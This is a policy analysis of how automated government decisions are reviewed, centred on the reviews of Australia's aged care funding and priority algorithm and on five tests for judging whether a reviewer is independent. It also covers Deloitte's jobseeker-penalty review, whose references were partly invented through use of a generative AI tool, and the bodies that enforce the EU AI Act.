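In the first week, the agency stops the actions that would be hardest to undo, such as cancelling payments or recovering debts, but keeps making routine payments. It lets trained officials override the software if they give written reasons. It also estimates what each protection will cost and sets a date to reconsider it. The reviewers copy the software, the rules, the data and the change logs before anyone can alter them.

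The legal and coding check takes the first four weeks. A lawyer asks the questions that the Commonwealth Ombudsman gives its investigators: what law authorises the decision, what law allows software to make it, and whether it involves judgement or discretion. If it does, the lawyer also asks whether the agency took independent advice before automating it. Meanwhile, an engineer runs test cases close to the legal limits, and caseworkers read a small random sample of files. The reviewers have to keep their document requests narrow because the Ombudsman usually gives agencies 28 days to answer a large request, which would take the whole four weeks. It may allow 14 days for a small one.

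The interim report comes out in week 6, after the agency has had a few days to correct errors of fact. It lists the faults found, the parts of the system that nobody has tested, and the protections that should stay in place. If the check finds no faults, the report must not present that as clearance. If the chance of a fault was 50% at the start, finding none in a 4-week check that detects 60% of faults lowers that chance only to about 29%. Finding none in the 40-week review would lower it to about 5%.

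England's care regulator offers a precedent for splitting a review in this way, although that review covered how it assesses care services, not software. According to the Care Quality Commission's *Terms of reference published for the second phase of the review*, Sir Mike Richards finished the first phase in mid-October 2024, and the second was due to begin in November and build on his findings.

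The full evaluation starts in the first week and runs until week 40, even if the agency has already made a repair. Reviewers measure the error rate, compare groups, interview staff and people affected, and test whether the repair worked. Any criticism of individual officials belongs in this evaluation, and they should have time to reply. The Cabinet Office accepts that an inquiry may need an indicative deadline, but warns that nobody can set one accurately before seeing the evidence. If the reviewers need longer, they should publish the reason, and the agency should decide at the same time whether to extend the protections.

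The government's reply also needs a deadline. A House of Lords committee asked in 2014 for replies to inquiries within three months, and another repeated the request ten years later. The government has called six months more realistic because ministers have to cost new policies and agree them across departments. If the heating agency waited for the reply before repairing its software, a wait of six months instead of three would mean about 1,300 more wrong decisions. The agency should therefore answer the interim report's legal and coding findings within four weeks, and ministers can take up to three months after the final report to answer the rest.

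In its reply, the government should say whether it accepts each recommendation, why, who will act and by when. The terms of reference should also let the reviewers return to check on progress. The chair of the UK's inquiry into infected blood products kept it open after his final report to do this, but he could only because his terms of reference covered the government's response.

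## Four reviews of Australia's aged care assessment algorithm

Four reviews have looked at the algorithm that sets home care funding for older Australians, and at least two of them are still running. Nobody planned them as stages of one review. The Senate began an inquiry in November 2025, the month the algorithm took over these decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in April 2026, the health department started its own review in June, and the government announced an independent one in October.

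### From an interview to a funding level

Support at Home is a federal programme that pays for services such as nursing, showering and cleaning, so older people can stay out of residential care. To join, a person needs an assessment with the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New tool to improve aged care assessments* dates the tool to July 2024, 16 months before Support at Home began. An assessor visits or phones, asks about the person's health, memory and daily life, and enters the answers.

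An algorithm then places the person in one of eight funding levels, worth between A$10,731 and A$78,106 a year. Academics writing in the Hindustan Times calculated that an error of one level changes a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

The algorithm follows a points system in the Aged Care Rules 2025, according to the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to the Senate. It starts with how well the person manages physical tasks. Someone with dementia who is physically able to shower may count as independent, even if showering alone is unsafe for them. The algorithm may then direct them towards a lower level before taking their dementia into account.

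A second algorithm determines how long the person waits for a place, using these points:

| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Urgently needs home support services | 2 |
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Has a cognitive impairment | 1 |
| Is Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander | 1 |
| Is homeless or at risk of homelessness | 1 |
| Has waited over six months and lives in a small rural town or remote area | 1 |

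People with five or more points are classed as urgent, those with four as high priority, those with two or three as medium, and the rest as standard. A widow with dementia who lives alone in Sydney and urgently needs help at home gets four points, so she is not classed as urgent. When the programme began, no non-Indigenous city resident with secure housing could reach five points, however ill they were. At the end of December 2025, only 129 of the 131,366 people in the queue were classed as urgent, or about one in a thousand. Urgent cases should get care within a month, while the estimated wait for standard cases is seven to eight months.

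Assessors had expected to be able to correct a bad result. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department promised them an override in early guidance but removed it before the tool went live. According to SocialMag, assessors still prepare a support plan and approve some services, but only within the limits the algorithm sets. The funding decision is therefore automated, even though a trained person conducts the interview.

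Lynda Henderson, a former carer on the working group that helped design the tool, told reporters that the group had meant it to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments. The government removed the override for the sake of consistency.

### Requests for internal review

People who disagree with a result can ask the department for an internal review, which can take up to 90 days. About 800 had done so by April 2026 and 989 by early June, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024-25. Liao describes this as a nearly sixfold rise, but the 989 requests came in about seven months, so the monthly rate rose about tenfold, from 14 to roughly 140. Publicity may explain some of the increase, since the tool was already a political issue. Egan (2026), in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, reported that the independent MP Monique Ryan had asked in Parliament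 in February whether the reforms were "robo aged care", a reference to Robodebt.

By early June the department had finalised 606 of the requests. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and the department found that 102 had no legal standing. These figures leave 65 requests unexplained. The department changed 59% of the 224 decisions it is known to have reviewed on their substance. As with tribunal appeals, this is not the system's error rate. The large number of withdrawals also needs explaining. Some applicants may have got what they needed through a new assessment, while others may have given up or died.

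### The first reviews and the first repairs

The Senate's Community Affairs References Committee opened its inquiry into Support at Home in November 2025, according to the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Our submission to the Support at Home Senate inquiry*. The terms of reference, listed in the Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs' *Support at Home Program*, include prices, financial hardship, rural services and the effect on hospitals. None mentions the algorithm, which came into the inquiry mainly through a term about access to services.

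In April 2026, accounts differed on what the Ombudsman was investigating. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that he was examining complaints about the assessment system but not the algorithm. A week later, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) welcomed an investigation into the use of the tool. The Ombudsman ultimately examined the tool's legal basis and how the department ran it, but not whether its results were clinically right.

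The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said in March that the tool was "doing a good job". By June he was "not satisfied" with how it set priorities and ordered an urgent departmental review of the way it did so, HelloCare reported. This review was the narrowest of the four because it concerned a person's place in the queue, not whether their funding would cover the care they needed.

The government made two fixes before any of the reviews finished. On 6 June it amended the rules so that anyone diagnosed with motor neurone disease gets five points and becomes an urgent case. The fault was obvious because the disease can progress far faster than the queue moves, so the change was quick. But people with other fast-moving illnesses still have to collect points for circumstances such as living alone or being close to homelessness.

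The other repair, also in June, allowed assessors to correct mistakes in a completed assessment. Previously, someone whose assessor had entered a wrong answer had to ask for a formal review. If a second assessment now gives a different funding level, the assessor's manager chooses the more appropriate of the two. The change does not help a person whose answers are all correct but whose funding is still too low.

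### The Inspector-General's evidence

The Inspector-General of Aged Care is an independent statutory officer who monitors how the government runs the aged care system. She appeared before the Senate committee on 24 June and made her written submission in July. She argued that a full assessment of need would include working out which services a person requires and what they cost. In her view, the algorithm assigns a funding level without doing this, and people then have to fit their care to the money.

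Her evidence that results are often wrong is weaker than her criticism of the priority points, which anyone can check by reading the rules. She cites media coverage and accounts given to her office, including some from people who felt they had no option but to enter residential care. These accounts are a good reason to test the algorithm, but they cannot show how often it fails.

She also raised a problem with the new system's greater reliance on phone assessments, in which the assessor cannot see how a person moves around their home. Many assessors told her that older people understate how much help they need, and someone with early dementia may not realise they need any. An override would not solve this problem, because an assessor's judgement may be no better than the algorithm's if both have only the same misleading answers.

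The rights in the new Aged Care Act also give people little help against the algorithm. The Act's Statement of Rights places duties on care providers but not on the government, so someone with too little funding cannot use it against the department that runs the tool. The main complaints body is part of the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission. The Inspector-General thinks it is wrong to rely on frail people to complain after the harm has happened.

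Two of her 19 recommendations concern the algorithms directly. She asked that, by the end of 2026, the government let clinical assessors override inappropriate results, and that it act on the Ombudsman's findings within six months of their release. She also wanted the urgent review widened to cover whether the tool gives people enough support as well as whether it ranks them correctly, with its methods and evidence published by the end of the year. The independent review announced in October covers both funding and priority, but will report later than she asked.

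### What the Ombudsman found

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a 104-page report with ten recommendations on 26 October 2026, about six months after announcing the investigation. He concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably. His main legal finding, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), was that assessors have no authority to replace the algorithm's decision, even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. He also wrote that the department "may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created, as quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

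The Ombudsman's criticism of the lack of transparency drew on the royal commission into Robodebt. The commission had recommended that people affected by automated decisions get a plain-language explanation and a way to seek review, and that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms. It had also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Ombudsman found that the department had complied with neither recommendation, and called the tool a "technological black box".

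The Australian National Audit Office describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, so it should be easy to examine. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed this, but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce results. That is a good test, and an advocate could easily run it by applying the published rules to 20 completed assessments and checking whether all 20 funding levels match.

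The department defended its preparation, saying it had run 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024-25 to adjust the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Liao reports that evidence to a separate Senate hearing showed the algorithm was never trialled before launch. These accounts can all be true, because trialling the questions shows whether assessors can use them and get consistent answers, but not whether the final rules turn those answers into the right amount of money. The Ombudsman found that the government's descriptions of the earlier work gave the impression that it concerned the current model, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

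He also found faults in the human part of the system. The department had awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts to the organisations that carry out assessments. It did not make sure that they met the quality controls in those contracts, or check that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. It also made too little use of complaints to detect faults. The finding on qualifications matters for the dispute over an override, because an override relies on the assessor's judgement. The department should check those qualifications before it gives assessors the power to change results.

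The Ombudsman wrote that a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent. This finding concerns what the department can demonstrate, and it would stand even if most people had received the right funding. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or estimate how many people had received a wrong one. He therefore called for an independent clinical evaluation and a wider review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm.

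The comparison with Robodebt is limited because Robodebt's income averaging had no legal basis, while the aged care points are written into the rules. Software that applies those rules exactly may still give a person too little care, in which case the remedy is to change the rules.

### How to test clinical accuracy

The independent review announced in October covers both the funding and the priority algorithms. The government has promised to publish the review's report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027. The review will fill the gap left by the Ombudsman only if the reviewers compare the algorithm's results with people's actual needs.

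According to academics writing in the Hindustan Times, the best method is to assess a large number of people, establish what care each one needs, and then check whether the services they receive lead to good outcomes. The academics found no public evidence that anyone had done this for the tool. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person who gave a particular set of answers would need. The tool also combines 11 questionnaires, each with its own error rate. If each were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people (0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57). That exaggerates the problem, since many small errors would not change anyone's funding level, but nobody can tell by how much without testing the final result.

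The reviewers could do a useful part of this in a few months. They could send experienced clinicians to visit a random sample of recently assessed people and choose a funding level for each without seeing the algorithm's result. Because there is no reliable estimate of the error rate, measuring it to within 3 percentage points would take about 1,070 visits. The reviewers would need extra visits to people with dementia and people assessed by phone, the two groups the Inspector-General was most worried about.

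The direction of the disagreements would be as informative as their number. The academics suspect that the algorithm gives people systematically less than experts would. Australian Greens' *Greens Call on Labor to scrap broken aged care assessment tool* (2026) goes further, citing a television investigation as proof that the tool was designed to under-assess people. Suppose the clinicians disagreed with the algorithm in 200 cases. If the differences were random, the algorithm would give the lower assessment in about 100 of them, and very rarely in more than about 115. A count of 130 or more would be strong evidence that the algorithm consistently assessed people lower than the clinicians did. It would not show that anyone had intended this, and the clinicians might have been too generous.

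This review is too short to track whether people's care keeps them well. The government also plans to evaluate Support at Home as a whole, and the Inspector-General asked it to confirm that the evaluation will examine whether people's funding matches their full care needs.

### The four reviews compared

The Senate committee published an interim report in November 2026 with 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reported that the committee had extended its inquiry by a year, to November 2027. Senators from the governing Labor Party reserved their views until the final report.

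| Review | Start and length | Scope | Powers and expertise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate inquiry | November 2025; two years | The whole programme | Public hearings and recommendations; relies on witnesses for technical evidence | Interim report November 2026; final report due November 2027 |
| Ombudsman | April 2026; about six months | Law, administration and transparency | Can compel evidence but only recommend changes; expert in law and administration | Ten recommendations, October 2026 |
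| Departmental review | June 2026; ordered as urgent | Priority algorithm only | The department knows the system, and the minister can change the rules | The independent review now covers the same algorithm |
| Independent review | October 2026; up to about eight months | Funding and priority algorithms | Outside reviewers who report publicly | Due in the first half of 2027 |

The Ombudsman did not need clinical data to find that assessors lacked the power to correct a result. The government could therefore have decided on an override in October, without knowing how often the algorithm is wrong. However, changing the weight that the rules give to dementia before the clinical evidence arrives could create new errors. If the government waits for the independent review before deciding either question, it could miss the Inspector-General's late April 2027 deadline for acting on the Ombudsman's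 report.

The committee heard that more than 6,400 people had died while waiting for Support at Home funding, according to figures from earlier in 2026. Many of them were very old or seriously ill, so the number does not show how many would have lived longer with care.

### The dispute over an override

The government opposes a general override on grounds of cost and equal treatment. Aged care funding is limited, and the department says a standard assessment distributes it consistently. Assessors who see a person struggling have a reason to raise that person's funding and little reason to lower it, so overrides could be expensive.

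About 390,000 people had ongoing packages in June 2026. If assessors moved 5% of them, or 19,500 people, up one level at an assumed average cost of A$10,000 each a year, the total would be roughly A$195 million a year. That would support about 6,500 people at home at the Inspector-General's figure of roughly A$30,000 each. With a fixed budget, those 6,500 people would have to wait longer.

The Inspector-General counters that too little home care also costs money. A year of residential care costs taxpayers about A$123,000 per person, which is A$93,000 more than support at home. On these figures, the overrides would pay for themselves if they kept about 2,100 of the 19,500 people, or 11%, out of residential care for a year. The true break-even share would probably be higher, because people on the edge of residential care cost more than average to support at home. Even so, the cost of the overrides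 does not by itself settle whether to allow them. The government also spent A$1.4 billion less than planned on aged care in the last financial year, according to figures the MP Rebekha Sharkie cited in Parliament. Rae blamed providers for being slow to expand, and pointed out that Labor had doubled the aged care budget to A$44 billion.

Instead of an override, the government proposed a case-review route. In July, Rae announced that assessment organisations would be able to refer a case to the head of the department if the tool had not captured a person's needs. The government now expects the route to open in January 2027, for use in exceptional circumstances. When the Ombudsman recommended that assessment officials be able to substitute their own decision, the department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to this narrower route.

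The Ombudsman welcomed the referral route but doubted that it was enough. Under his proposal, an official could replace any result that was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. Under the government's plan, an assessor may find that an ordinary mistake isn't exceptional enough to refer, and must wait for the department after referring a case. If many assessors refer cases, the department could become a bottleneck, as critics feared when the disability scheme reserved a similar power for its chief executive. The Inspector-General told the Senate that the plan appeared to fall well short of allowing independent clinical decisions. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called it "a sensible approach" but wanted to know how people could appeal.

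One advantage of central review is that a small team can treat similar cases alike. If assessors could override results instead, written reasons and spot checks would keep some of that consistency. If assessors kept overriding the same kind of result, the department would learn which rule to change.

On 2 July the Senate passed a private member's bill to restore the override, against the government's wishes. The opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, introduced the bill and the Greens co-sponsored it. It would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result, require decision letters to explain how the tool was used, and give a right to reassessment to anyone who believes the tool has assessed them wrongly since 1 November 2025. The bill must also pass the House of Representatives to become law. An October petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human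 decide*, accuses the government of blocking it. In late November the Senate committee was still asking for the law to change, and assessors still could not change results they thought were wrong.

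## Which bodies could do the reviewing

Four reviewers examined Australia's aged care algorithm. Two of them, the Senate committee and the Ombudsman, did not need the government's permission. The third was the health department, which reviewed its own system. The government announced the fourth review and chose its scope. Governments call many kinds of reviewer independent, so it helps to have tests of independence that anyone can apply by reading a statute, a contract or published terms of reference.

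### Five tests of independence

1. Who appoints the head, and who can dismiss them? A head whom the minister can dismiss at will, or whose term is about to come up for renewal, has a reason not to embarrass the minister.
2. Who sets the budget and the terms of reference? A government can keep a reviewer away from a problem by leaving it out of the terms, or by paying for only a few weeks' work.
3. Can the body start its own investigations? If not, nobody may examine a system until the agency is ready to admit that something is wrong.
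4. Can it compel evidence? A reviewer without this power sees what the agency decides to hand over.
5. Can it publish without permission? An unpublished finding helps neither the people affected nor other agencies with similar software.

A reviewer that passes these tests is hard to silence but may still do the job badly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office had most of these freedoms when it investigated Robodebt in 2017, but the income averaging continued for two more years. A team that fails every test may find a coding error faster than anyone else. Independence matters most when the findings could hurt the agency, for example by requiring it to repay thousands of people.

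### Departments and appointed experts

A department's own team fails all five tests because its members work for the people whose system they are checking. Unlike outsiders, the team knows the system, can open every file and can begin a repair the same day. But it tends to share the department's assumptions. For example, DEWR's testers checked the jobseeker penalty software against the department's own business rules, which were out of date.

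A minister or agency that wants an outside view can appoint an expert, as England's care regulator did when it asked Sir Mike Richards to review its assessments. The minister or agency chooses the expert, sets the terms and pays for the review. The expert usually can't compel anyone to answer questions, or open a second investigation if the first finds a different problem. The public's main protections are the expert's reputation and the embarrassment to the government if the expert resigns or complains in public.

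Before accepting the job, an expert can improve these odds by asking for published terms, direct access to the software and data, and a fixed publication date. The Australian government's promise to publish the independent review of the aged care algorithm is political, not legally binding, but people would notice if the government broke it.

### Deloitte's review of the jobseeker penalties

Consultancies can supply engineers that many agencies lack. They are no more independent than an appointed expert, and they may also hope for more work from the same client. In December 2024 DEWR hired Deloitte to examine the Targeted Compliance Framework, the penalty system that the Ombudsman was also investigating. A letter from Deloitte in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* describes the job as an assurance review, including an in-depth comparison of the software's code with legislation and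 policy. Deloitte delivered a short statement on 18 June 2025 and a full report on 4 July.

DEWR chose the reviewer, agreed the scope, supplied the evidence and published the result. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) acknowledges that Deloitte did not follow Australian auditing standards, did not independently verify what the department told it unless the report said so, and was not hired to interpret the law. The last limit is serious because the first item in the scope was whether the policy, rules and software operated consistently with social security law, and a reviewer who can't interpret the law can only compare software with someone else's reading of it.

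Deloitte nevertheless found faults that a purely legal investigation would probably have missed. Programmers had repeatedly bypassed the system's rules engine with hard-coded fixes, leaving thousands of lines of duplicated, conflicting or needlessly complex code. No complete map linked the rules to the code, so any change could break something elsewhere. DEWR had blamed three "IT defects" for errors affecting at least 1,326 people. Deloitte found that in two of the three cases the software was doing what its designers had specified in 2018, but the specification was wrong.

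Deloitte also found no evidence that the software had ever included a step for exercising the discretion that the law required. It credited DEWR's internal checks with eventually finding 45 cancellations that went ahead during a pause, but noted that the checks had not prevented them. Deloitte concluded that it could not give assurance about the system or its decisions. The department had paid for a review with unwelcome findings, which counts against the view that consultants only tell clients what they want to hear.

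Some of the report's references then turned out to be invented. On 22 August 2025 a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) a list of errors that a welfare academic had noticed. According to the letters in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI*, the report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. One of them appeared on five pages. The report also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that did not seem to exist, and gave the wrong title for one by Terry Carney. Carney's article is about conditions on welfare payments, but the report used it to support a point about software architecture. The shorter statement listed academic literature among its sources of evidence and gave one of the non-existent books as an example.

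With DEWR's consent, Deloitte used a ChatGPT-based tool on the department's own cloud system to analyse the code. Shortly before delivery, its staff also used ChatGPT and an in-house generative AI tool to complete the citations and shorten a summary of Amato, a Federal Court challenge to a Robodebt debt. The published summary contained errors. Deloitte said staff had reviewed the output and corrected some mistakes but missed others.

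Deloitte wrote to the Department of Finance that it had told DEWR the nature and cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, replied that Deloitte had never told DEWR that generative AI was the cause. She asked Deloitte to correct its letter and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) reports that Finance officials confirmed the refund, about 22% of the A$440,000 contract, at a Senate hearing. The officials also said they had learned of the errors from the media.

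Deloitte checked its own report, under the oversight of its chief risk officer, and called the check an "Independent Review". The firm corrected the references, revised the court summary, edited the text and disclosed the use of AI on the code. It said none of this changed the findings. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' web page for the new version, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), mentioned only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". The department replaced the report with a further corrected version on 3 February 2026.

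Checking references would not have caught every mistake. The original statement estimates that 194,670 people had their payments suspended in the last quarter of 2024, "or on average, 48,667 per month". That average is the quarterly figure divided by four instead of three, and it should have been about 64,890.

The invented references do not refute the findings about the code, because those findings were based on the software itself, DEWR's documents and interviews. The Ombudsman, who had the legal power to demand evidence, reached the same conclusion about the missing discretion in August 2025. But Deloitte's interview notes and many of the documents it used are not public. Readers have to trust that Deloitte used them carefully, and the mistakes in the parts they can check give them less reason to do so. The academic could find those mistakes only because DEWR had published the report.

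### Australia's AI Review Committee

In June 2026 the Australian government announced the AI Review Committee, a group of officials that would give agencies non-binding advice on risky uses of AI. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which advises the government on its digital projects, said the committee would look at new uses that an agency still rates as high risk after adding safeguards, and at new uses that an agency considers highly sensitive, complex or novel.

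The committee does badly on the independence tests. Its chair is the chief executive of the Digital Transformation Agency, and the other five members hold government posts. The Privacy Commissioner holds an independent statutory office, but the other members include officials from the tax office and the public service commission. According to iTnews' *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee*, the Department of Finance was to choose the members from within the public service, while the Digital Transformation Agency drafted the terms of reference. The announcement mentions no power to compel evidence.

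A bigger weakness is that the committee advises on a serious incident only after the agency has finished its own response and remediation. DEWR was still inviting jobseekers to claim compensation three years after lawyers had raised the problem, so the committee could have waited at least that long to examine the incident. The incident might never have reached the committee, because the software followed fixed rules and the agencies might not have classified it as AI.

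The Digital Transformation Agency's *About the AI Review Committee* says the committee reviews incidents to find lessons for the rest of government. For that purpose, the committee can reasonably wait until the agency involved has dealt with the incident, since a group of busy officials would only get in the way of an emergency repair. The document also says that the committee does not replace each agency's own responsibility. This is fair, because a department with the committee's approval might feel less need to check its own system. But if the committee waits, someone else has to be able to step in while people are still losing money.

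New South Wales has a similar committee with more distance from government. NSW Government's *AI Review Committee* lists the academic Edward Santow as its chair, and agencies must refer any system that the state's assessment framework rates as high or critical risk. The committee can still only advise, and its usefulness depends heavily on how honestly agencies complete the assessment. Both committees would be more useful if they published their advice alongside the agency's reply, so that outsiders could see when an agency had ignored it.

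### What the law gives the Commonwealth Ombudsman

An ombudsman has much firmer protection than any of these reviewers. The *Ombudsman Act 1976* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 1976) sets out the Australian law as it stood in February 2025, and most of the tests have a clear answer under it.

The Governor-General, who acts on ministers' advice, appoints the Ombudsman for up to seven years. The government cannot dismiss an Ombudsman for an unwelcome report. Removal requires a finding of misbehaviour or incapacity and the agreement of both Houses of Parliament, apart from special rules on bankruptcy and absence. If the Governor-General suspends an Ombudsman, the suspension lapses unless both Houses vote for removal. The arrangement has two weaknesses. The government can reappoint an Ombudsman, who may therefore want to please it towards the end of a term, and the minister chooses an acting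 Ombudsman when the post is vacant. A single longer term would deal with the first.

A separate tribunal sets the Ombudsman's salary, but the office's funding comes through the government's ordinary budget. Within that budget, the Ombudsman decides what to investigate and how. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's manual, staff often prepare a paper comparing possible topics and estimating how long each would take, and the Ombudsman picks one.

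The Ombudsman has unusually strong powers over evidence. It can demand documents and answers from officials and private contractors, and can ask the Federal Court to enforce the demand. Witnesses can't refuse to answer on the ground of self-incrimination, and departments can't withhold their legal advice. That advice often shows when an agency learned that its system might be unlawful, as the draft advice DEWR received in March 2024 did. Investigators can also enter an agency's offices, or read its electronic records remotely after giving written notice. The Attorney-General can block access to some material, including Cabinet deliberations and information that would harm national security.

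The responsible minister can insist on a consultation before the Ombudsman reaches a final opinion, but cannot change that opinion. If an agency fails to act on a report, the Ombudsman can inform the Prime Minister and then send a special report directly to both Houses of Parliament. The minister must table the Ombudsman's other reports to Parliament within 15 sitting days of receiving them.

The Ombudsman can only recommend changes, with one small exception. It applies when a law gives an official a power to decide but sets no deadline, and the tribunal could review the decision. If someone complains about the wait, the Ombudsman can certify that the delay is unreasonable. The law then treats the delay as a refusal, which the person can appeal.

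Two less familiar powers suit automated systems well. The Ombudsman can report that an agency followed a rule correctly but that the rule itself is unjust, a finding that could apply to the aged care points system. He can also ask the Administrative Review Tribunal for an advisory opinion on a legal question, or recommend that the agency ask, which it must then do within 30 days. An investigator who suspects that software breaks the law could get an opinion this way without waiting for someone to appeal.

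The Act also doesn't let the Ombudsman investigate a minister's own decisions or the intelligence agencies. If a minister personally decided to remove an override, for example, the Ombudsman could examine the department's advice but not the decision itself.

### Other standing bodies

National auditors usually choose their own topics and have a legal right to an agency's records. They are good at checking the same safeguards across many agencies, as the Netherlands Court of Audit did with nine algorithms. They are less likely to work out whether a particular person should have received a payment, and they normally don't judge the merits of government policy.

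Data protection authorities check how organisations use personal information. In the EU they can order an agency to change or stop its use of data, and many can fine public bodies. In December 2021 the Dutch authority fined the national tax administration €2.75 million over its use of childcare benefit applicants' nationality data. But software can use accurate data with proper permission and still misapply benefits law. An authority can also learn little about an agency's software from outside the agency. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* describes a review of the websites of 23 agencies that are legally allowed to automate decisions. A check like this can show that an agency has published nothing about its software, but it cannot show whether the software makes correct decisions.

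Human rights bodies know discrimination law and can notice when a neutral-looking rule harms one group. They are less useful when an error affects everyone equally. Their influence may also be indirect. In the aged care case, the Australian Human Rights Commission set out the principles it expected automated decisions to meet, while the Ombudsman investigated.

A sector inspector, such as the Inspector-General of Aged Care, knows how a service works and which failures hurt people most. This knowledge helped the Inspector-General explain why phone assessments could miss early dementia. But an aged care inspector would have no reason to notice the similar fault in the jobseeker software.

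Tribunals, unlike all these bodies, can replace a wrong decision, but only when someone appeals.

The powers below are typical ones, and the details vary between countries.

| Reviewer | What starts a review | Evidence it can demand | What it can order | Expertise | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department's own team | A manager's decision | Whatever managers release | Repairs, if managers agree | The system and its history | Faults in its own assumptions |
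| Consultancy | A contract | Whatever the contract allows | Nothing | Software and management | Anything outside the contract |
| Appointed expert | A request from a minister or agency | Usually none | Nothing | The expert's own field | Evidence the agency withholds |
| AI Review Committee (Australia) | A risky new use of AI, or an incident the agency has already dealt with | No stated power | Nothing | AI, privacy and security | Harm while the agency is still responding |
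| Ombudsman | A complaint or its own decision | Documents, answers and legal advice | Almost nothing; it recommends | Administrative law | Ministers' own decisions |
| National auditor | Its own programme | Records and data | Nothing; it recommends | Spending, controls and performance | Results nobody recorded |
| Data protection authority | A complaint or its own decision | Records on the use of personal data | Changes, bans and often fines in the EU | Privacy and data | Legal errors that involve no misuse of data |
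| Human rights body | A complaint or its own inquiry | Varies widely | Usually nothing, but it may go to court | Discrimination and rights | Errors that affect all groups equally |
| Sector inspector | Its own programme | Records from its sector | Varies; often nothing | How the service works | The same fault in other sectors |
| Tribunal | An appeal | Evidence in that case | A new decision | Law and individual facts | People who never appeal |

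No body in the table can both examine a whole system and correct each person's decision. An ombudsman who finds a fault needs the agency to repay people, and a tribunal that corrects one case needs someone else to look for other cases with the same error.

### The Dutch coordinator and the EU's new authorities

The Netherlands has tried to close the gaps between regulators by asking one of them to coordinate the rest. Since January 2023, a unit in the Dutch data protection authority has gathered information about the risks of algorithms across sectors and published regular reports on them. Other regulators keep their own powers and cases. A coordinator can notice that a fault in one agency's software is likely to exist in another's. But to do this the coordinator must know which systems exist, and in 2024 the public register was still missing most of central government's AI systems.

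A Dutch draft law of April 2026 would extend this model. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the EU's AI Act, ten existing bodies, including the financial markets regulator and the central bank, would enforce the Act in their own sectors. The data protection authority and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure would jointly coordinate enforcement, and the inspectorate would also be the official contact point. This division lets each body use its knowledge of its sector, but someone harmed by an AI system may struggle to work out which of the ten to approach.

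The AI Act required every EU country to name its enforcement bodies by 2 August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the European Commission's list included only eight of the 27 official contact points in March 2026. By mid-June, the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had named both kinds of authority the Act requires: one to supervise AI systems and another to approve the organisations that certify them. Twelve had done so only in part, and six had named neither. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* warns that countries that miss the deadline may face infringement proceedings.

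Most governments have turned to existing bodies. Cyprus gave the whole job to its communications commissioner, while Ireland divided supervision among 15 bodies and planned a new office to coordinate them. Spain created a new agency in 2023, and in June 2026 the lower house of Poland's parliament voted to set up a new commission.

A new body is not necessarily independent. Spain's agency is autonomous but belongs to the ministry for digital transformation. An existing institution can be even less independent, as in Hungary, which has given the supervisory role to its minister for enterprise development. The Act requires these authorities to work independently and impartially, but a minister can hardly review a system independently when it belongs to the same government.

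These supervisors also have a narrower job than an ombudsman. The Act adapts the EU's system for checking product safety, so they mainly check whether an AI system meets the Act's requirements. A system may meet them and still apply last year's benefits law instead of the current one. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's income averaging. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an existing watchdog, supervises the EU's own institutions under the Act and can fine them in certain circumstances.

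Article 77 of the Act gives a separate role to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, ombudsmen and data protection authorities. They can obtain documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems if they need it to do their existing jobs. All 27 countries have named theirs. Latvia lists only its ombudsman and Hungary only its data protection authority, while Belgium, Germany and Spain each list 20. This power strengthens existing bodies at little expense. For example, a discrimination investigator can ask for a system's technical records without first proving that it discriminated.

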